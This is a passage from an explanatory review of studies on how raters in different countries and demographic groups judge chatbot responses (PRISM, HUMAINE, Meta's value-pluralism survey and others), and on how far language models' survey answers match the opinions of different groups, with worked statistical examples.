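At two points apart, the US and Africa shifts are about four standard errors, which is more than chance would be expected to produce even in the largest of 189 shifts. The Asia shift is about three standard errors, which is borderline. At one point apart, all three shifts are about two standard errors or less, and chance would produce several that size. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater than the table shows, because the ranked data leave out about a sixth of the participants.

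PRISM doesn't establish which regional shifts exceed chance, because its appendix doesn't compare each shift with those in random groups of the same size. The appendix does test how the overall ranking changes with the number of people, the method of calculation and the margin for a tie. Llama 7B's fall in Asia has the weakest support because it comes from half as many people as Mistral 7B's rise in Africa, which is equally large.

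### When people happened to judge the same response

PRISM also contains a tiny, unplanned fixed-response study, because in 40 cases two or more people sent the same message and received exactly the same response. The highest and lowest scores in each case were 35 points apart on average. Eight people received "Hello! How can I assist you today?" in answer to a greeting and scored it from 21 to 100. Three people who asked whether God exists got the one-word answer "yes" and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

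In another 44 cases, one person received identical responses from two or three models. The scores for these duplicates differed by 6 points on average, with a median of 1 point, so imprecise use of the slider can't explain most of the 35-point gap between people. But people usually saw the duplicates side by side. They might score the same response differently on another day, as the PRISM rater who gave one greeting three clashing scores did.

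Some of the gap may come from how people use the scale. Kirk and colleagues describe two people who prefer the same response, but one scores everything high and the other scores everything low. The low scorer may be a harsh judge, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Comparing responses only within a conversation removes the effect of harshness, but it also hides cases where every model serves the person badly.

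Despite these large differences between individuals, Kirk and colleagues found only minor differences in how demographic groups distributed their scores. We can't tell from the 40 cases whether groups judge the same responses differently, because there are too few cases and too many of them are greetings.

### HUMAINE's larger groups

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) compared 28 newer chatbots using judgments from 23,404 people in the UK and the US. All three authors work at Prolific, which runs HUMAINE and sells researchers access to participants. Prolific therefore has a commercial interest in findings that suggest it matters who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues also recruited through Prolific for PRISM, so the two studies could share the biases of people who sign up for paid online tasks.

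HUMAINE participants chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous chatbots at once. After at least three exchanges, they chose the better chatbot, or a tie, on four qualities and then overall. The qualities were task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; and trust, ethics and safety.

Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. The groups overlap, so a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

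Even if a group makes 2,000 comparisons, spread evenly over 28 chatbots, each chatbot appears in only about 143, and its win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. That is about as uncertain as a win rate from a PRISM group of 100 people. Petrova and colleagues therefore fitted one multilevel model to all the comparisons instead of ranking the chatbots separately within each group, so that each group's estimates could draw on everyone's data.

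### How the HUMAINE model works

The model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for ties and for differences between groups. It works as follows for each of the five questions.

1. Each chatbot has a general skill score, estimated from all participants.
2. Each chatbot also has an adjustment for every age band, ethnic group and political group. Within each of these traits, a chatbot's adjustments average zero, so a positive adjustment means that a group likes it more than the other groups do.
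3. When a person compares A with B, A's advantage is the gap in skill plus the gap in the adjustments for that person's groups. The model divides the second gap by √3 to stop three traits from having an outsized combined effect.
4. The model converts the advantage into the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B. With an advantage of η, and a number ν that sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = exp(η) / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

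P(tie) = ν / (exp(η) + exp(−η) + ν)

5. The model estimates how much the adjustments vary across each trait. If age bands barely differ, it pulls all the age adjustments towards zero, so that a lucky run of wins in one band has little effect.
6. For the overall ranking, post-stratification weights the groups by their share of the population. The model then predicts how many points each chatbot would win against the other 27, with half a point for a tie.

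Suppose A has a skill of 0.30 and B has a skill of 0.10. Among people under 35, A's adjustment is +0.20 and B's is −0.10. Among those aged 55 or over, the signs are reversed. Ethnicity and politics make no difference, and ν is 0.22. For a younger person, A's advantage is 0.20 + 0.30/√3, or 0.37, so A wins 62% of the time, ties 9% and loses 29%. For an older person, A's advantage is 0.20 − 0.30/√3, or 0.03, so the two are roughly level, with A winning 46% of the time, tying 10% and losing 44%.

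Fitting all the traits together helps to separate their effects. If older people are more often Conservative, a chatbot popular with Conservatives will look popular with older people too. The model can distinguish the two effects because the data also include younger Conservatives and older Labour supporters. However, it only adds the effects together, which assumes that age matters in the same way in every ethnic and political group. The DICES ratings gave some reason to doubt this kind of assumption, since the effect of sex seemed to differ between ethnic groups. The model also has no term for the individual rater or the topic of the conversation.

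### Age moves the ranking most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues averaged how many places a chatbot's rank in a group differed from its overall rank. The average was 2.8 places across age bands, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, shows the age pattern most clearly. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 or over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people than younger people, and came first in the older group in both countries.

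Chance contributes to these averages, because they count every movement in either direction. Even if two groups had identical tastes, their estimated rankings would differ a little, especially lower in the table, where many chatbots are statistically indistinguishable. But Petrova and colleagues recruited age, ethnic and political groups of similar size, so chance should affect them similarly. If chance accounts for at most about 1.3 places of movement for ethnicity, it probably doesn't account for all 2.8 for age. The comparison isn't exact, because the model pulls adjustments towards zero more strongly for traits that seem to matter less, which can exaggerate the difference between age and the other traits.

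HUMAINE recorded no comparable results for sex or education, so age is the strongest of only three traits. An overall ranking can also be right about the winner but hide a difference between age bands. Gemini ranked first overall and among older people, but people in the youngest band disagreed about whether Magistral should be ahead of it.

### Why most comparisons on safety were ties

Participants called a tie in only 10% of comparisons on the overall winner, but in 65% on trust, ethics and safety. This could mean that the chatbots were about equally safe, or that the conversations gave people little to judge. Petrova and colleagues favour more specialised tests because of the second possibility. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included sport and cooking. A request for a soup recipe, for example, gives people little basis for deciding which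 chatbot is more ethical.

The high tie rate therefore doesn't contradict the disagreements about safety in DICES, whose raters judged responses to deliberately provocative prompts. HUMAINE shows that such disagreements rarely come up when people choose their own topics, but it doesn't show that people would agree about a dangerous response if they saw one.

Ties on the overall winner also became more common with age, from 9.7% among people aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 or over. Ties on task performance rose from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a chatbot should do. Older people may also have asked questions on which the chatbots performed more alike, or may be more willing to call a tie when two responses are close.

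### A split between the UK and the US

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data up to June 2026, covers 51 chatbots and 23,707 people. It reports that the DeepSeek models and Alibaba's flagship Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK.

Prolific gives no uncertainty intervals for this split. A difference of three or four places out of 51 can reflect a very small difference in preference, because chatbots in the middle of the table win about half their comparisons against their neighbours. If neighbouring win rates are half a percentage point apart, a difference of two percentage points between countries moves a chatbot four places. Prolific uses this reasoning to reconcile the split with its finding that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain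 only about 1% of how individuals judge.

Prolific attributes the difference to Americans tending to prefer chatbots strong on substance and Britons those strong on style. This fits the four examples, but the categories are loose. The same update describes Anthropic's Claude models as having moved from an emphasis on style to a balance with substance within one generation. It would be a better test to classify the chatbots without knowing where they were popular, and then check whether the pattern holds.

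### Taste or topic?

PRISM suggests that topics may contribute to both of HUMAINE's main contrasts. Older and younger participants in PRISM asked about different subjects, and some of its most homogeneous clusters were about British or American politics.

Refusals are one way that topics could affect a ranking. In PRISM, responses that contained a refusal scored about 9 points lower than others, after allowing for length and formatting. If Americans ask about abortion more often, they may get more refusals, and a model that refuses often would then rank lower among them even if people everywhere dislike refusals equally. But the lower scores may overstate that dislike, because they may partly reflect difficult questions to which all the models responded badly. People's choices don't clearly show that they avoid refusals either. When at least one model refused, people chose one that hadn't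 73% of the time, but if one of four responses is a refusal, a random choice avoids it 75% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues ranked chatbots using a balanced subset of conversations, so no group had more conversations about controversial subjects than another, but the groups could still discuss different subjects. People in Texas might discuss gun laws, for example, while people in Tel Aviv discuss the war in Gaza. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their separate experiment on how well a model chosen by one group suits others has the same weakness.

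HUMAINE sends every message to both chatbots, so both get the same topic in each comparison. But older and younger people may still discuss different topics. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the conversations afterwards, and health was the most common subject, at 13%. They used these labels to describe the data but not to calculate the rankings.

Suppose health makes up 20% of older people's conversations and 10% of younger people's, and a chatbot wins 60% of comparisons about health and 45% of all others. Its win rate would be 48% among older people and 46.5% among younger people. That 1.5-point gap could move it a place or more in a crowded part of the ranking, but probably not the eight places between Magistral's rank among the youngest and oldest Britons. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole age effect, unless chatbots' win rates vary far more between subjects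 than in this example or the age groups ask very different questions within each subject. Topic could explain much more of the UK–US split, because that split is small.

The direct way to check is to compare groups within one topic. Kirk and colleagues did this for men and women in PRISM, model by model, but they warn that many of the comparisons rest on only a few people. PRISM has about 30,000 first-round responses, of which 70% were assigned to a topic. That leaves an average of 45 responses for each combination of the 22 topics and 21 models. The Asia group, with 4% of the participants, would contribute fewer than two of those 45.

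## Do people in different countries choose different responses to the same prompt?

On everyday prompts, people in different countries favour much the same mix of values, though they differ in how often they choose a chatbot's ordinary response. The main evidence is a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, carried out mostly at Meta and reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Everyone chose among the same responses to the same prompts, translated where necessary, so the survey could separate differences in preference from differences in topic, which PRISM and HUMAINE couldn't do.

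### Sixty prompts and two value scales

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race. Participants saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60 and chose the best of four responses to each. The prompts included "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for a funny wedding toast to a groom the user once dated. In India, half the participants read in Hindi and half in English.

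Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all four responses. One was the default, which it wrote when asked only for a short answer. For the other three, the researchers had it write responses that reflected different values, then picked one from each end of a value scale and a balanced one from the middle.

For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey.

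- *Traditional to secular-rational.* Traditional values stress religion, family ties, authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason and are more accepting of social change.
- *Survival to self-expression.* Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first scale with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." A traditional response might express hope that the user's faith will give them strength, while a secular one might remind the user that healing takes time. For the second scale, one could imagine a survival response that starts with funeral costs and household income, and a self-expression response that encourages the user to mourn in their own way.

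Choosing a secular-rational response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person's position on this scale was their average score. The other scale worked the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. The main analysis left out every prompt where the person chose the default.

### Similar countries, varied individuals

In all five countries, scores on both scales clustered around the balanced midpoint, with many people on either side. The distributions were so similar that Zhang and colleagues conclude the scales don't explain differences between countries on these prompts. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel built the scales from questions that divide countries sharply, such as how important God is in a person's life and whether abortion is justifiable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their prompts, such as a request for a headline for a blog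 post about Miami, were too ordinary to bring out such differences.

With 3,000 people per country, chance would move a national average by less than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, so small samples don't explain the similarity. However, an average over many prompts can hide differences that cancel out. If Brazilians preferred more religious condolences than the French but more secular travel advice, the two countries could have the same score. The scores also leave out the other 30% of prompts, whose responses varied in their views of gender roles or in individualism.

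The spread of scores within countries is harder to interpret because each person's score depends on very few choices. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, or seven per scale if they were evenly divided. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves, on average, fewer than three choices per scale that count toward a person's score.

If people with three counted choices picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses, all 27 possible sequences of choices would be equally likely. Seven of these give a score of exactly 0.5, ten give a lower score and ten give a higher one. So even if people had no preference, their scores would cluster around the midpoint, with many on either side. Nobody judged the same prompt twice, so the survey can't show how much of the spread comes from lasting differences between people and how much comes from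 people choosing inconsistently.

There is some reason to think part of it is real. In an earlier, exploratory study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe the response they wanted if none of those offered suited them, and they wrote their own responses to four more prompts. When the researchers classified these texts by the values they reflected, the same two scales stood out. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the study doesn't show how stable each person's preferences were.

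### How often people chose the default

The clearest difference between countries is one that the main analysis leaves out.

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default |
|---|---|
| US | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Random clicking would give 25%, so participants in every country chose the default more often than chance, but far more often in the US than in India. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If attentive Indians chose the default as often as Americans did, about 72% of Indian participants would have had to click at random to bring the rate down to 35%. Americans may simply like the default style more. Translation may also matter, since the default was originally in English and most participants outside the US read a translation. Comparing Indians who read Hindi with those who read English would help to separate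 the effects of language and country, although participants chose their language and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues excluded choices of the default response because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values. Including it often gave people two responses from that end of the scale and only one from the other. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though many people in every country remained on the survival side. Scores on the traditional versus secular-rational scale stayed balanced.

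Excluding default choices also creates a problem. For example, an American might see seven prompts on the traditional scale and choose a secular default five times and a traditional response twice. Without the default choices, she scores 0 and looks entirely traditional. With them, she scores 5/7, or 0.71, and looks fairly secular. The first score covers only the prompts where she rejected the default, so it doesn't measure her preferences in general.

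### What "41% of human preferences" means

The paper's best-known figure is that language models' English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. To calculate it, Zhang and colleagues had 21 models respond freely to the same prompts, 20 times each. An automated judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with the balanced one that participants had seen. It gave a response 1 for being more secular-rational than the balanced one, 0 for being more traditional, and 0.5 for a tie, and it scored the second scale the same way. In English, nearly all the models averaged above the midpoint on both scales.

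The researchers then took the lowest model score on each scale and found that 41% of people had average scores at least that high on both. Someone who falls just short on one scale therefore counts as unrepresented. If the two scales were unrelated and 64% of people reached the minimum on each, only 41% would reach it on both.

Americans chose Llama's default more often than the three alternatives put together, so the other 59% don't necessarily dislike what chatbots write. Random choice could also produce a similar figure. If everyone had three counted choices per scale and picked at random, and the lowest model scores were exactly 0.5, then 17/27 of people would meet each threshold and about 40% would meet both. Real choices surely weren't random, but we can't tell from the 41% how many people have a stable preference for something the models don't offer.

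The scoring also makes the models look more extreme than the people. A person scores 1 on a prompt only by choosing the response written to represent the secular end, but a model scores 1 if its response is even slightly more secular than the balanced one.

The judge seems accurate enough to detect the general lean. On the labelled responses from the survey, it was right 80% to 84% of the time on the traditional scale and 88% to 91% on the survival scale, depending on the language. The researchers had picked those responses because they were clearly distinct, so ordinary responses may be harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues also advise against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between models. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models produced more traditional and survival-oriented responses.

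### Raters can't choose a response they never see

The models' shared lean matters because developers usually create a comparison by drawing several responses independently from one model. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's word choices are. Even at a fairly high temperature, only 15% of sets of four responses to the survey's prompts, averaged across the models, contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. Changing the temperature didn't reliably widen the range of values.

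At that rate, a developer who collects comparisons on 1,000 prompts gets about 150 sets that include a traditional response. In the other 850, a devout rater and an atheist may both have to choose among secular condolences. If they pick the same one, the data will show agreement, although the devout rater might have preferred a response about faith to all four. The reward model will still score a religious condolence if the chatbot writes one, but it will have few human choices to base that score on. Recruiting more devout raters wouldn't help much, because they would see the same secular responses.

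Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. They ask one model to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". For example, when they independently sampled four GPT-4o responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When they asked for diverse values, one response welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for just five minutes.

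With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response rose from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction mentions neither religion nor security. Many sets still lacked one or the other. What counts as diverse also depends on the model, so values that rarely appear in its responses may stay missing. And people will probably disagree more when choosing among deliberately contrasting responses than among those they get in ordinary use. The survey's responses were also deliberately contrasting, which makes the similarity between countries more striking.

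### What it changed in training

To test whether this helps a chatbot learn a particular taste, Zhang and colleagues paired about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses. The first set was sampled independently from one Llama model, the second was PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third came from one Llama model by negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o then acted as a rater with a fixed taste, for example one who always prefers the more traditional response. The researchers used its choices to train two Llama models by four methods. Finally, GPT-4o compared each trained model's responses with those of the untrained model and picked the one that better fitted the taste.

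A win rate of 50% means training changed nothing. These results are for the smaller model, trained with direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model.

| Taste to be learned | One model, independent draws | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

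Contrast between the responses in each set evidently mattered more than the number of models. Even a preference for secular-rational values, which the models already lean towards, was hard to learn from responses that were all about equally secular. Negatively correlated sampling didn't improve every result. When the researchers put ten example choices in the smaller model's prompt instead of retraining it, the method gave a win rate of 43% for survival values, compared with 49% from PRISM's responses.

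GPT-4o made the choices and graded the results in this experiment, with no human participants. The experiment therefore tests only whether the responses differ enough to teach a chatbot a known preference, not whether people with traditional values would like the resulting chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on these two scales, and they are more confident that ordinary sampling fails than that their method works.

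### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Raters first judged responses to prompts the researchers supplied, then wrote their own prompts, so the dataset combines both of the main designs. In the first exchange, three of the four responses came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default response. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

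Unlike the survey, the dataset doesn't come from nationally representative samples. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters, half of the French raters had at least some graduate education, and all raters needed some English. Among US raters, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches target shares for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education or politics.

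The choice of prompts limits what the dataset can show about differences between countries. The researchers told the model that generated the supplied prompts to avoid politics, physical health and human rights, among other subjects. National differences seem most likely on these subjects. Raters could raise some of them in their own prompts, but then people in different countries would not be judging the same responses.

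### British and American views of moral dilemmas

A smaller study of more contentious material found a large gap between UK and US raters, but it had very few people from one of the two countries. *Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons of responses to personal dilemmas, such as what to do when a relative asks for money and you are short of it yourself. Among the nine models that produced the responses, Qwen1.5-110B's rank differed by up to seven places between UK and US raters.

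There were 181 raters from the UK and only 26 from the US. If everyone made a similar number of comparisons, the Americans made about 160. The rankings compare each of the other eight models with a single reference model, which leaves about 20 American comparisons per model. The standard error of a win rate from 20 comparisons is about 11 percentage points, so a model that Americans liked exactly as much as the reference could easily show a win rate of 30% or 70%. That difference could move a model from the bottom of the nine-model ranking to the top.

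Wang and colleagues, who also measured raters' empathy with a questionnaire, suggest that it may explain the gap. In discussing the rankings, they write that UK raters were more empathetic and ranked Qwen lower, but they report higher empathy scores for US raters in their table. They probably swapped the two countries in the discussion, because Qwen ranked third overall, which would be unlikely if UK raters, who made up seven-eighths of the sample, had put it near the bottom.

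The empathy result comes from larger groups because the researchers split the raters at the median. Llama-3-70B ranked fifth among all raters but first or second among those with high empathy. Raters called it emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B. If later studies confirm this, two people of the same age, sex and nationality could consistently want different advice because of a trait that preference datasets rarely record.

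### First language and softened responses

Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, tested a small model that rewrites harmful responses to make them safer. Fifty-seven employees of one multinational company each compared 12 original responses with their rewritten versions, and chose the rewritten one 66.8% of the time. Speakers of South Asian languages had 50% lower odds of choosing it than native English speakers, speakers of Romance languages had 30% lower odds, and speakers of other languages had 40% higher odds, but the overall effect of first language was not significant.

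Part of the explanation is that odds ratios make differences look larger than percentages do. English speakers chose the rewritten response 69% of the time, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. Halving those odds gives 1.1 to 1, or 52%. That is still a gap of 17 points, but there were only nine speakers of South Asian languages. If seven of them had chosen like the average English speaker and the other two had always picked the original, the group's figure would be 54%. The "other" group had only about five people and leaned the opposite way, so the differences partly cancel when all 24 non-native speakers are combined.

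The study did report a significant effect on the three items about fairness, with non-native speakers 85% less likely to choose the rewritten response. This figure must refer to odds, because participants chose the rewritten response 88% of the time on these items. The overall rate couldn't be that high if the non-native speakers, who were nearly half of the participants, rarely chose it. The published totals can be used to estimate how the choices were divided.

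| Items | English first language, chose rewritten response | Other first language, chose rewritten response |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 272 of 396 (69%) | 185 of 288 (64%) |
| Three on fairness (estimated) | 95 of 99 (96%) | 56 of 72 (78%) |
| Other nine (estimated) | 177 of 297 (60%) | 129 of 216 (60%) |

By this estimate, the two groups differed by 18 points on the fairness items and not at all on the other items. Across all 12 items, the gap is under 5 points, which chance could easily produce in a sample this size. The fairness result depends on about 20 choices of the original response, and Candello and colleagues found the difference mainly on one item, about marriage.

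Even there, first language may not be a good proxy for culture. All participants read the responses in English, and some of the rewritten ones were clumsy. One told a writer who had asked about clothes that there must be room for creativity "as long writers continue producing fresh perspectives". Non-native speakers might choose the original responses because they are easier to follow. Participants also said in interviews that a harmless response is no use if it doesn't answer the question. Their choices varied far more between items than between language groups, with 98% choosing the rewritten response on an item about moral values and 9% on one about patriotism.

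## Whose opinions do language models express?

Language models tend to answer survey questions more like people in Western countries than people elsewhere, and within the US slightly more like Democrats than Republicans. Studies from 2023 to 2026 have found this lean, although its size varies a lot with how researchers ask the questions. There is much weaker evidence that the lean reflects the beliefs of the raters whose judgments help to train chatbots.

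In studies of *opinion alignment*, researchers ask a model questions from a survey that people have already answered, then determine whose answers the model's most resemble.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a group

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test made up of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. The questions came from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. The researchers compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

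A person picks one option per question, but a model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities of the answer letters (A, B, C and so on), left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. They could then compare the model's spread of answers with that of a group of people.

They measured the gap with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work it takes to turn one spread into the other. Work here means the share of answers moved, multiplied by the number of steps along the scale. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the alignment score is

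alignment = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

A score of 1 is a perfect match. For example, we can compare one group's answers with those of three imaginary models on a question about how much people worry about gun violence.

| | A great deal | Some | Not at all | Alignment with the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| Model X | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |
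| Model Y | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Model Z | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.85 |

To match the group, 30% of Model X's answers would have to move two steps, from "not at all" to "a great deal". The distance is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, and the alignment is 1 − 0.6/2, or 0.70. Model Y always gives the group's most popular answer, but 30% of its answers would have to move one step and 20% two steps. Its distance is 0.7 and its alignment is 0.65, lower than Model X's, even though Model X leans the opposite way from the group. Model Z, which answers at random and so has no lean, scores higher than both. A high score therefore requires a spread of opinion similar to the group's, not just the same favourite answer.

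### Before and after tuning on human feedback

A *base model* has only learned to predict text, mostly from the internet. Developers then tune it, partly with human feedback, to behave like a chatbot. These are the alignment scores of one base model and one tuned model from each company.

| Group | OpenAI davinci (base) | OpenAI text-davinci-003 (tuned) | AI21 j1-grande (base) | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
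|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched all five groups worse than its base model did. Its score fell by 0.11 with very conservative people and by 0.05 with liberals, so it ended up closer to liberals mainly because it moved away from them less. Its scores fell overall because, like Model Y, it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues shifted each group's answers towards its most popular option in the same way, the model's answers matched those of liberals and moderates on contentious topics, so it was giving the most common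 liberal answer as if all liberals agreed.

Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, but the table shows a small shift in the same direction. j1-grande was 0.025 closer to very conservative people than to very liberal ones, while the tuned version was 0.004 closer to the very liberal. However, the companies published few details, and the models in each pair may differ in more than their tuning.

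All nine models were farther from the US public than even the least typical of the 60 groups was. Most were about as far from it as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. The base models' higher scores may partly reflect guesswork. The small base model ada scored highest of the nine with each of the five ideological groups, as one might expect if it spread its answers widely, like Model Z.

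A newer comparison, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), controls for more of this. Three open base models and their tuned versions answered 59 Pew questions about the economy in free text, as if in an interview, and a second model sorted the answers into the survey's four options. On average, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers 0.46 steps from the human ones, and the tuned version 0.70. Random answers would have been 0.58 steps away. The other two pairs showed the same pattern.

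Tuning also distorted the differences between groups. When the researchers had the models answer as members of groups such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, the base models produced gaps about 70% as large as the real ones, while the tuned models' gaps were roughly double the real size. Yet the tuned models were generally better at estimating the percentages when asked for them directly. They seem to have the information but not to reproduce it when they answer as a member of a group.

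*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) repeated OpinionQA on GPT-4.1, a much later OpenAI model, and found that the political lean was still there on average, but slight. The model's alignment was 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. On a question with four options, that gap of 0.047 is about a seventh of one step, such as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

### Countries, nationalities and languages

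In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries, as OpinionQA had done with American groups. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one chatbot model from Anthropic, where they did the work. Like OpinionQA's measure, theirs compares two distributions of answers, but it is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance and ignores the order of the options, so confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" counts as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree".

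Without further instructions, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ greatly from what people there said. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of about 1%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

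Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. Its answers became most similar to that country's, but sometimes because it relied on stereotypes. About 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, about the same share as in the US. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default, but 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian, with an explanation about Orthodox Christianity and traditional family values.

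Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. In Turkish, for example, the model defended people's right to call publicly for violent protest, although 57% of people in Turkey said the government should be able to prevent it. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it gave the majority's view.

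### Do the findings hold for newer models?

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also found a Western lean. The eight models it tested were closest to opinion in countries such as the US, Canada and Chile, and a poor match for Myanmar and Egypt. Unlike the earlier study, it found that asking in the local language brought answers closer to local opinion, in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Newer models may handle other languages better. The two studies may also have set different standards, because an answer can move towards the Russian average and still be closest to the American one.

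The effect of language may also depend on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini for ten countries and compared their advice with answers to the World Values Survey. The advice was generally more individualist than the survey answers, especially for Nigeria. Japan was the one exception, which the paper attributes to a stereotype of traditional Japan that the survey no longer supports. Using the local language made Claude's advice more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's. Asking for advice is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but ten dilemmas is a small sample. The comparison also assumes that people with collectivist values want collectivist advice.

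Naming a nationality in the prompt still helps only partly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which this made later GPT versions match 71% to 81% of countries better but did not remove their Western default. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of nearly every scale and far from the real values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models' answers within a country varied much less than real people's.

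Models are even worse at predicting individuals' opinions. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen3 the profiles of 100 World Values Survey respondents, including their sex, religion and decade of birth, and asked the models to predict each person's answers to questions about gender, politics and religion. The models did only slightly better than chance. For example, one man born in the 1970s had agreed that university matters more for boys than for girls, but a model given his profile strongly disagreed. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to training on human feedback, but their results can't show this because they didn't test any base models. A few demographic traits may also be too little information for any method to predict what one person thinks.

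### Are the opinions an artefact of the questionnaire?

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argue that survey tests can produce the opinions they are meant to measure. They examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must agree or disagree with each statement, with no neutral option, and the test then places them on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales.

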